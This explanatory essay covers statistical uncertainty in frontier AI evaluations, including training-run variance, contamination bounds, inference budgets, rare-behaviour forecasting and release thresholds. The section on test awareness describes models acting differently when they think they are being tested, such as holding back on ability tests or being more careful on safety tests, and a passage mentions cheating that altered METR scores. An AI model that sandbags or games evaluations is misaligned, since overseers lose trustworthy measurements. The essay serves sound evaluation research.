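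Tests on stronger models support this. Tironi and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that such methods rarely beat the plain average of a random sample of tasks when the new model is stronger than the earlier ones. They also cite work by Cordero Encinar and colleagues in which a method that chooses tasks as results come in did beat that average. So these methods don't always fail, but an evaluator who wants to run fewer tasks on a new frontier model should at least include a random sample.

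*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's scores on some benchmarks from its scores on others, using a table of 84 models. Its predictions were more accurate for higher-scoring models, and also when the table included recently released models and at least one whose scores closely tracked the new model's. The first model to move well beyond its predecessors is the least likely to have such a close match in the table, so its high scores may not make it easier to predict.

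## Training data and other conditions nobody can vary

The developer trained the model once, on one data mixture, so an evaluator who guesses the spread between training runs from cheaper models cannot check the guess on the expensive one. She could check a similar guess about scaffolds by running the expensive model with a second scaffold. A reader who asks only about the finished model can ignore the missing check on training, unless the training data contained the test tasks. It matters much more to a reader who wants estimand C, the score to expect if the developer ran the same recipe again, or the score the model would have had with different data.

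### One model is one draw

The finished model's true score is C + *r*, where *r* is the number of points that chance in this training run added or took away. Every mark includes the same *r*, so the results determine only the sum, as they did with a single prompt. Nobody can tell from the model's 120 successes whether runs of its training recipe differ by half a point or by ten.

Sellam and colleagues could estimate how much BERT's results varied between training runs only because they trained it 25 times. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples both training runs and test examples, so with one run its estimate of the variation between runs would be zero. In one comparison, they tested whether training from scratch on altered data reduced gender bias more than adding the altered data at the end. Leaving out either source of variation would have made the evidence look stronger than it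 was. The p-value was 0.005 counting only the variation between runs, 0.053 counting only the choice of test examples, and 0.132 counting both.

Testing the same model on more benchmarks doesn't eliminate run-to-run uncertainty, because all its scores come from the same training run. Li and Ni used two measures of how difficult training images were for an image classifier. When both measures came from one run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28. If the run-to-run errors in a model's benchmark scores were equally correlated, an average over a very large number of benchmarks would still have about half the run-to-run standard deviation of a single score.

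A developer can also use the checkpoints saved during training as a source of information. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model 20 times, ten times with different starting weights and ten with the data in a different order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across these runs also varied more across the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). These R² values show that the two kinds of noise rise together, but not that they are equally large. To estimate one from the other for a frontier model, the developer would have to assume that the relationship found in small models still holds.

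### What repeated training shows

Average accuracy varies fairly little between training runs of small models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its models and data. They trained one model for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. At the largest size, one billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points for some recipes on most tasks. With that spread, the 95% interval for C in the running example would be 52% to 68%, only slightly wider than the usual one.

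Fine-tuning can be less stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that the variance between its training runs was roughly twice the usual sampling variance, though this ratio comes from only a few runs of one recipe. In the running example, the same ratio would mean a standard deviation of 4.9 points between runs and an interval for C from 48% to 72%.

Two training runs can have the same average score and still differ on many individual tasks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It measured how often two runs gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If task results in the running example were equally unstable, a second training run could score 60% again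 but have a different result on about 48 of the 200 tasks.

Two of the ten largest models were outliers. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy suffered, so a normal distribution fitted to the other eight would have given a poor idea of the risk. Two in ten is a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 51%. A company that watches an expensive run closely might notice such a spike and restart from an earlier checkpoint, so the models it releases might vary less than these did.

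Safety measures may vary more than accuracy between training runs. Across the 25 BERT models, accuracy on a test of pronouns was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. The same test measures gender bias by correlating a model's treatment of occupations with the real proportions of men and women in them. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Sellam and colleagues attribute a large part of the range to the pretraining seed, but the measure uses only 60 occupations. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large variation in bias scores and suspected that the tests were unreliable. Either way, a developer can't defend a single bias score by showing that accuracy hardly changes between runs.

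Results also differ between single questions and whole benchmarks. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) used the *PolyPythias* models and found that results on questions from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, varied more between seeds than results on most other questions. Yet Heineman and colleagues found little noise in the average HellaSwag score between checkpoints. Both findings can hold if gains on some questions cancel losses on others. An evaluator who reports the average would then see stable results, while one who wants to know whether the model can handle a particular question would not.

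### Extrapolating from smaller models

Evaluators who can't retrain the large model can train small ones in its place. König and colleagues analyse this and two other substitutes for the missing experiment. They start by defining the effect that the experiment would measure. For a change *a* to a recipe *ψ*, such as adding mathematical texts to the training data, it is

*τ*(*a*; *ψ*) = E[*y*(*a*) | *ψ*] − E[*y*(∅) | *ψ*],

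where *y*(*a*) is the score with the change and *y*(∅) the score without it. A small-scale experiment measures *τ*(*a*; *ψ*′) for a scaled-down recipe *ψ*′. The result applies to the large model only if the two effects are equal or differ in a predictable way, and small models alone can't show whether that is so.

The assumption works best for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Predictions of benchmark scores have a mixed record, and scaling rules often fail when the developer also changes the data.

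*DataDecide* tested this assumption for the choice of data by checking, for each pair of its 25 recipes, whether the one that did better with 150 million parameters also did better with one billion. It did in about 80% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the small models were useful, but relying on them would have meant choosing the wrong data one time in five, even though the larger models were only about seven times their size. None of eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did better with the same amount of compute. The reliability of small experiments also depended on the test. Very small ones could identify the better recipe for ARC-Easy, while for the reading test BoolQ almost nothing smaller than the full-size run helped.

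Scores are harder to predict on some benchmarks than on others. *Signal and Noise*, Ai2's own summary of that study, describes predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's scores from models with at most one billion parameters. The relative error was below 0.1% on HellaSwag and 15.7% on MBPP, a programming test. On a true score of 60%, a relative error of 15.7% would be more than 9 percentage points. Some of this error is unavoidable because the large model's own score fluctuates between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues treat that fluctuation as the lowest error a prediction can reliably achieve, so any smaller error is due to luck.

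To estimate the spread between seeds at frontier scale, an evaluator would need to know how it changes with model size, and the existing experiments are poorly suited to showing this. *DataDecide* completed its repeat runs only at the largest size and stopped those at smaller sizes early. *PolyPythias* ends at 410 million parameters, the size with the two outliers. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten models with seven billion parameters each, which is closer to the frontier but still far from it. The experiments would also have to repeat the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, because chance affects those stages too.

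More runs with small models also can't show how much results vary on tasks that are too hard for those models. If small models fail all 200 tasks whatever the seed, the measured spread between runs is zero only because every run gets the lowest possible score. König and colleagues make the general point that nobody can study emergent behaviour, meaning abilities that appear only above a certain model size, in models below that size.

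A developer could measure the spread directly by repeating the full training run, but three runs in total would give only a rough estimate. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Grok 4, the two additional runs would cost $980 million.

### Comparing models that already exist

An analyst can study full-scale results without training any new models by collecting published models' scores, sizes and whatever is known about their data, and looking for patterns. König and colleagues call this the observational approach. To treat a pattern as the effect of a training choice, the analyst has to assume that the models trained with that choice were otherwise like those trained without it, that every choice of interest occurs in the sample, and that one developer's choice doesn't affect another's results.

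The first assumption is the most doubtful. Newer models reach a given score with much less computing power, perhaps because their architectures are better or because their training data increasingly resemble benchmark tasks. An analyst who doesn't know the data mixture can't separate the two explanations.

Selective publication also biases the comparison. König and colleagues cite evidence that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published the best score. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants whose scores differ only by independent noise with a standard error of 3.5 points. The best score will exceed the true score by 5.3 points on average. A reader who sees "120 of 200" can't tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of ten, even by reanalyzing the 200 marks.

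An average effect across many model families may not apply to any particular one. Comparing published models is also unsuitable for estimating *r*, because two such models differ in architecture, data and seed all at once. The gap between their scores therefore does not indicate how much two runs of the same recipe would differ.

### Variation inside one run

The third substitute uses a single training run and compares different parts of its data. A language model trains on millions of documents, and researchers can measure memorisation without a second run by comparing the model's behaviour on documents it was trained on with its behaviour on similar ones it wasn't.

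A plain comparison is fair only if the two groups of documents are alike. They may differ if, for example, the developer removed duplicates from only one group. One remedy is to compare how the model's results on each group change during training, assuming they would have changed in parallel if the model had seen neither group. A developer who plans ahead can do better by randomly choosing which documents go into the training data. König and colleagues note that inserting artificial documents for this purpose reduced accuracy by up to 5% in one study and had almost no effect on it in another.

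Randomisation doesn't remove the main weakness, interference. All documents update the same weights, so training on one can change how the model handles another. The method also estimates the average effect of many documents rather than the effect of a particular one. It can't measure variation between training runs either, because every document went through the same run.

A developer could, however, estimate how much it helps a model to have seen a task before, which bears directly on the 120 successes. The developer would put a random half of a new, unpublished benchmark into the training data and compare the model's scores on the two halves. With 100 tasks in each half, the difference would have a standard error of about 7 points. A 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points would require roughly 740 tasks per half. Interference would probably make the estimate too low, because training on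 one half may also improve the model's answers to the other.

### When the model has seen some of the tasks

Contamination turns the training data into an unknown that affects even a reader who cares only about this model. Suppose that the model saw a share *c* of the tasks in training. Let *q* be its success rate on those tasks and *s* its success rate on the rest, the clean score. The observed score is

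*p* = *cq* + (1 − *c*)*s*, so *s* = (*p* − *cq*)/(1 − *c*).

An outsider knows *p* but neither *c* nor *q*. For a given *c*, the extremes are *q* = 1 and *q* = 0:

| Share of tasks seen | Lowest clean score | Highest clean score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 63% |
| 10% | 56% | 67% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 40% | 33% | 100% |

The upper bounds are implausible because they require the model to fail every task it has seen. If the tasks it saw were no harder than the others, and seeing them didn't lower its score on them, the clean score is at most 60%. These assumptions don't change the lower bounds.

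These bounds ignore sampling error, which matters when a claim is close to the limit. One such claim is that the clean score is above 50%. If 13 of the 200 tasks were in the training data and the model solved them all, removing them leaves 107 successes in 187, and the 95% interval lies just above 50%. With 14 such tasks, the interval extends below 50%.

A model does not necessarily remember a task it saw in training. According to König and colleagues, a model that goes through its data once typically soon forgets what it saw early on, while repeated exposure leads to more memorisation. So *q* may be close to *s* if a task appeared once near the start of training, and close to 1 if copies of it appeared many times. Some researchers estimate memorisation by repeatedly fine-tuning a finished model on the relevant documents. König and colleagues warn that this overstates how much a model retains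 from ordinary pretraining, so a *q* estimated this way would make the clean score look too low.

Evaluators who use fresh tasks don't need to know either *c* or *q*, but they need many tasks. Suppose the model solves 104 of 200 newly written tasks, or 52%, which is 8 points below its score on the original tasks. That gap has a standard error of 5 points, so it could easily be chance. Rewritten versions of the original tasks give more precision, because most of the difference in difficulty cancels. If the model solves 96 tasks in both versions, 24 only in the original and 8 only in the rewritten one, the gap is again 8 points, but its standard error is 2.8 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 13 points.

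A clear gap may also arise because the new versions are harder. The evaluator can check this by giving both versions to an older model whose training ended before the original tasks appeared. If that model drops by 3 points, contamination accounts for perhaps 5 points of the 8-point gap, assuming the extra difficulty affects both models equally. The gap can also understate contamination if the rewritten tasks stay so close to the originals that the model still benefits from having trained on the solutions.

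The shorter time horizon that METR found for Claude Opus 4.6 on private tasks is ambiguous in the same way. It could be due to contamination of the public tasks or to any other difference between the two sets that made the private tasks harder for the model.

Testing a model on new tasks in the same style can't reveal whether it was trained on similar ones. König and colleagues describe an attempt by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues to remove the advantage such training gives by fine-tuning every model on material relevant to the test. The results supported the view that this kind of practice explains much of the apparent progress in efficiency. However, the fine-tuning also changes the estimand from what a model could do when its developer released it to how well it adapts to a test after practice.

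### When only the logs remain

After a model is withdrawn, the evaluator can still regrade the answers she saved. If she saved several attempts at each task, she can also calculate how often the model succeeds at least once in a given number of tries, up to the number she saved.

Some conditions can be changed in only one direction. If the logs record when the model reached each answer, an evaluator can estimate its score with half the token budget by counting only the tasks it finished within that budget, but she can't find out how it would have done with twice the budget. Even the lower-budget score is approximate if the model could see how many tokens it had left, because it might have worked differently with fewer.

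When some logs are missing, the score can again only be bounded. Suppose that answers survive for 160 of the 200 tasks and a new judge accepts 90 of them. The score under the new judge is between 45% and 65%, depending on the 40 missing answers. If those would be accepted at the same rate as the others, the score is 56%. That assumption is reasonable if a disk failed at random, but poor if the software lost mainly the longest transcripts, since long attempts often come from hard tasks.

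The evaluator can learn very little from this model's logs about how an untested prompt or scaffold would affect it. She can test the model's successor, but the effect on one model poorly predicts the effect on another, and she can never measure the effect on this model directly.

### When the model believes it is being tested

A model may behave differently if it takes a task for a test. It might be more careful on a safety test than it would be with a real user. On a test of ability, it might try harder, or hold back if its training has given it a reason to. The model's belief about whether it is being tested is therefore an evaluation condition, but an outside evaluator can't set it directly, as she can set the temperature. She can make the tasks more realistic and search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Finding no such remarks is weak evidence that the model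 didn't take the task for a test, because it may not write down everything that influences its answer.

The algebra is the same as for contamination. If the model believed that 30% of the 200 tasks were tests, its success rate on the other 70% was between 43% and 86%. Telling the model that the tasks are real doesn't isolate the effect of that belief, because the added sentence changes the prompt and may itself make the model suspicious.

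The developer can intervene in the model's internal states. She first compares the states produced by obvious tests with those produced by ordinary use, looking for a pattern that separates them. She then repeats the evaluation with that pattern suppressed. Anyone with the weights could do the same, but only the developer has the weights of a closed model.

Suppressing a pattern can also damage the model, so the experiment needs a control. Suppose the score falls from 60% to 55% when the developer suppresses the pattern, and to 59% when she makes an equally large change in a random direction. The belief would then account for about 4 of the 5 points, provided the pattern she found captures that belief. If obvious tests also tend to be shorter or more artificial than ordinary requests, she may have suppressed the model's response to artificial text and left part of its belief intact.

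### A prior or only bounds

An analyst could take a prior for the spread between training runs from the models that researchers have trained repeatedly. The analyst could instead use no prior and report only what the data imply, which for C would be almost nothing. Without an assumption about *r*, a single model that scores 60% is compatible with a recipe whose average is 30% or 90%. Such a range wouldn't help a developer decide whether to repeat the recipe, and few researchers would believe its extremes.

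The argument against the prior is that later results cannot correct it, however many tasks the evaluator adds. If the prior comes from models with a billion parameters and spreads are larger among frontier models, the interval will be too narrow and the results will not reveal the error.

I think the prior is the better choice for seeds, because seeds are random draws. Unless the developer trained several models and kept the best, she didn't choose this seed for its effect, so it makes sense to average over the others. Only the size of the spread is in doubt, and the analyst can handle that with a tipping point. As with prompts, the claim that the average is above 50% holds as long as the standard deviation between runs is below 3.7 points. The 2 points from *DataDecide* are within this limit and the 4.9 points implied by the fine-tuning experiment are not, so the claim depends on which estimate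 the reader trusts.

Data mixtures and contamination result from developers' decisions. One company may filter out benchmark tasks carefully and another may not try, so there is little reason to treat a new model as a random draw from the two. Suppose an analyst assumes that *c*, the share of tasks the model saw in training, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%, and that the model solved every task it had seen. Her average estimate of the clean score, the score on unseen tasks, is 55%. The 200 results don't support that figure over 51% or 59%, and a reader who saw only "55%" would not know that it depends on a guess about the developer's filtering. "Between 50% and 60% if the model saw at most a fifth of the tasks" is less convenient but states the assumption.

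A Bayesian can reasonably reply that the limit of one fifth is also a guess, and that someone choosing between two models may need a single number. She can still calculate one from the bounds using her own weights, but she can't recover the bounds from someone else's average. The developer could help her more than either method by searching the training data. If he reported that it contained at most 5% of the tasks, the range would shrink to between 58% and 60%, before accounting for sampling error, without any new runs.

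## Safety thresholds and the most capable setting

A developer may decide whether to release a model, or how strictly to guard it, by comparing a score with a threshold. Suppose the 200 tasks test hacking skills and the model passes if it scores below 70%. If half of all prompts give 50% and the other half give 75%, the average is 62.5% and the model passes. But an attacker who tries a few prompts and keeps the best one will get 75%. The average is appropriate for typical users, but safety decisions are usually about people who are prepared to search for a better prompt.

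### The best prompt instead of the average one

Two estimands come closer to what such a person could obtain. One is an upper quantile of the model's true score, for instance the 95th percentile. It is the value *s* for which

P(*S*(*m*, *c*) ≤ *s*) = 0.95, with *c* drawn from *Q*,

so one configuration in 20 does better. The other is the maximum over a stated set of configurations,

max *S*(*m*, *c*), over all *c* in the set.

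The quantile depends on how *Q* weights the configurations. The maximum does not use these weights, but it depends on which configurations are included, and adding more cannot lower it.

If the true scores of prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95th percentile is 66.6%. The best of 20 randomly drawn prompts has an expected score of 67.5%, the best of 100 about 70%, and the best of 1,000 about 73%. A claim about "the best prompt" therefore means little unless it states the number of prompts. Such a claim also depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed, because the maximum comes from the far tail, where an evaluator has the fewest results. An attacker who learns from failed prompts, instead of drawing new ones at random, may reach 70% in far fewer than 100 tries.

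Evaluators see noisy scores, and the highest usually belongs to a good prompt whose score was also raised by chance. The table assumes each prompt runs on a separate set of 200 tasks.

| Prompts tried | Expected score of the truly best prompt | Expected highest observed score | Expected true score of the prompt that came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.5% | 69.9% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 73.3% | 67.6% |

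With 20 prompts, the highest observed score is 2.4 points above the true score of the best prompt and 4.3 points above the true score of the prompt that produced it. If every prompt runs on the same 200 tasks, and variance splits as assumed earlier for dividing 1,000 calls, the 4.3-point error falls to about 1.7. Rerunning the top-scoring prompt on fresh tasks gives an unbiased estimate of its true score, which is a lower bound on what a better search would find.

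An attacker who can tell when she has succeeded can retry each task until something works. In the results that Ana and Ben shared, the model averaged 60% over four attempts per task, but it solved 140 of the 200 tasks (70%) at least once.

### How many tokens to allow

Elicitation is the effort to find conditions under which a model shows its full ability. It includes searching for prompts and giving the model more tokens. Most evaluations use only one budget, and METR (2026) describes a score at a fixed expenditure as the typical way to report results.

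In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, tested whether the usual inference budgets hide ability. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. All the models had the same ReAct scaffold, could summarise their earlier work when the context filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether a submission was correct and five without.

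| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

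The FrontierMath figure comes from twelve tasks and has a stated uncertainty of ±11 points. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because of the comparison's starting token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model couldn't tell which one. This scoring rule is appropriate for an attacker who can run an exploit to see whether it works, but it overstates the model's performance for a user who has to trust its final answer. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it, but in practice nobody who needs an answer to such a question has an oracle to check it.

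The evidence is strongest for hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget increased the success rate by roughly the same amount. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so almost any attacker could afford the larger budget.

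AISI later reported this effect using time horizons, defined here as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on narrow hacking tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so an evaluator who keeps the same token limit from year to year may understate both ability and progress.

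MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it covered. This is compatible with AISI's results if the plateau often lies beyond the token budgets that evaluators use. An evaluator can look for the plateau by plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on what the model could score with more tokens.

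It is hard to judge whether a curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the last doubling of the budget adds less than about 0.3 points, or 1 point for a tenfold increase. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes out of 500 attempts would exceed that limit. Some of the curves they classify as still rising may therefore be flat, and vice versa.

Short runs can replace some of the long ones. According to *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, whereas the full evaluation used five runs of 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks. But the tasks that a new model is the first to solve were hard to predict, and safety thresholds often concern those tasks.

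### From a small test to a large deployment

Some dangerous behaviour is so rare that a test of ordinary size will miss it. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 queries, a test with 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of producing one. In a million user queries, at least one harmful answer is practically certain.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates such risks from queries that have not yet produced the behaviour. It starts from each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a response shows the behaviour. A query whose first response does not show the behaviour may still have a *p* of 0.1%, which the evaluator can measure by sampling many responses or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its words.

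The forecast concerns the largest *p* among *n* queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which stretches out the differences between small probabilities. Results about extreme values suggest that, far enough into the tail,

log(share of queries with a score above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the point where the share is 1/*n*. The score at that point is the forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries. The method thus uses an estimated upper quantile to predict a maximum, without assuming the whole distribution is normal.

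In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts for four models from between 100 and 1,000 queries, and compared them with the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72%.

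A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, since a forecast of 1% would be compatible with anything from 0.1% to 10%. For most of the experiment, *p* was also only the probability of one particular harmful sentence. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled full responses and checked them for a keyword, and its forecasts were still accurate.

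The more serious limit is that the test queries and later queries came from the same source. Real attackers change their queries in response to what the model does, which Jones and colleagues did not study. A forecast based on past queries can't account for techniques invented later. Searching deliberately for harmful queries partly fills that gap, but the search may find queries too odd for any user to send, or miss the ones that matter. A developer who uses both methods at least relies on two different assumptions.

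### Weighing a wrong clearance against a false alarm

With an estimand and an error, the developer still needs a rule for deciding. She can make two mistakes: clearing a model that is above the threshold, or holding back one that is below it. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong clearance, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *P* the probability that the true value is above the threshold. Clearing the model has an expected cost of *PW*, and holding it back costs (1 − *P*)*F*. She should therefore clear it only if

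*P* < *F*/(*F* + *W*).

The right-hand side is her tolerance. If a wrong clearance is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the tolerance is 1%.

Suppose the threshold of 70% applies to B, the average over prompts, and the model has solved 120 of the 200 tasks with one prompt. With a flat prior and the usual standard error of 3.5 points, the threshold is 2.9 standard errors above the score, so *P* is 0.2% and the developer clears the model. Including a spread of 4 points between prompts raises the standard error to 5.3 points. The threshold is then 1.9 standard errors above the score, so *P* is 2.9% and the developer does not clear the model.

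The choice of standard error changes her decision only if a wrong clearance is between 33 and about 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, she would clear the model with either error, and above it she would clear the model with neither. Within the range, she would clear it using the usual error but not the fuller one.

The choice of estimand can matter more than either.

| Quantity compared with the 70% threshold | Chance of exceeding it |
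|---|---|
| Average over prompts, usual error | 0.2% |
| Average over prompts, fuller error | 2.9% |
| 95th percentile of prompts | 26% |
| Best of 100 prompts | about 50% |

All four rows come from the same 120 successes, and the last three also use the same assumed spread. If a developer worries about attackers but applies the threshold to the average, that choice largely determines her decision before she calculates any error. She also has to settle the scoring rules in advance. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

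If the result is close, a better design may resolve it. If the developer had divided the same 200 tasks among three prompts and again seen 60%, *P* for the average would have been 0.8%, and she could have cleared the model without any extra calls. With one prompt, she would have needed about 970 tasks. Both figures hold only if the spread really is 4 points.

### What guidance asks for and what developers report

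Official guidance on these questions is mostly permissive. NIST's draft guide on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, contains voluntary practices and was open for comment until the end of March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice and notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on it. The draft also acknowledges that a statistical analysis may not account for variation from prompt format. An evaluator who qualified her claims could therefore follow the draft and still publish an error bar that omits this variation.

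The Princeton researchers want the section on statistics to recommend reporting worst-case results and the severity of failures alongside averages. They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models. The agents often coped with real faults, such as a service that timed out, yet failed when someone reworded the request without changing its meaning. Reliability also improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025, so a higher average score is weak evidence of a better worst case.

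The International Network's guide does not cover agents or tests of safeguards, and it refers readers to NIST's draft, among others, for advice on agents. In November, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for superintelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains uplift as how much help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Uplift is closer to the safety question than a score is. A model that solves 60% of tasks adds little for an attacker who can already solve 55% alone, but a great deal for one who can solve none.

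The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories commit to matching the elicitation that realistic misusers could achieve, including their compute, scaffolds and tools. This standard is much closer to a maximum than to an average. Signatories also commit to a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty, for example from under-elicitation. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so two signatories with the same results could reach opposite decisions.

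Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. In March 2026, AISI observed that some organisations state the limits they place on tokens, turns, time or cost, but that the practice was not yet consistent. A reader who doesn't know the limit can't tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. Some developers have also examined how these limits affect results. McFadyen and colleagues cite Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model as evidence that extra compute improves results on hacking tasks.

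Developers have also acted on uncertainty without calculating a probability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it could no longer rule out the need. This amounts to a low tolerance for wrong clearances. However, outsiders can't check such a decision the way they could check a published *P* and tolerance.

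### How cautious the rule should be

The first argument for a conservative rule is that a developer can correct a false alarm by testing more and releasing the model a few weeks later, but can't take back the weights of a dangerous model after publishing them. Known errors in elicitation also mostly lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. Evaluators have limited time and money, attackers collectively have more of both, and people will keep finding better scaffolds after the release. An evaluation can also overstate a model's ability, for instance through contamination, but a low score from a hurried test is more worrying here.

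However, a strict rule also holds back many safe models. With the fuller error and a 1% tolerance, the developer clears a model only if it scores below 57.7%. A model whose true average is 60%, 10 points under the threshold, would fail about two times in three, and even one at 50% would fail 7% of the time. Each false alarm delays a useful product, perhaps including tools for people who defend against hackers. If nearly all alarms turn out to be false, staff will learn to explain them away, including the real ones.

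Several cautious assumptions can also combine into a much stricter standard than anyone intended. An analyst might assume the highest plausible spread between prompts, apply the threshold to the 95th percentile, and require a tolerance of 1%. Each choice is defensible alone, but together they make the standard too strict. It is better to be cautious in one or two visible places, such as the estimand and the tolerance, and to use realistic values for everything else.

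Better tests considerably weaken the objection about false alarms. If the developer ran 1,000 tasks with a new prompt for each, the standard error for B would be 1.6 points and, with the same tolerance of 1%, the cut-off would rise to 66.4%. A model at 60% would then almost never fail. A strict rule is therefore easier to defend when an alarm leads to more testing than when it leads straight to a ban.

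More testing would be less useful to someone who cares about the maximum, because she can't sample all the scaffolds that attackers might build, and the best one may not exist yet. But she can reduce the harm from a wrong clearance. If the developer offers the model only through an API, she can watch for misuse and withdraw access, so a wrong clearance might be 20 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 99 times. Her tolerance would then be 4.8%, and the same *P* of 2.9% would justify offering the model through the API while keeping the weights private.
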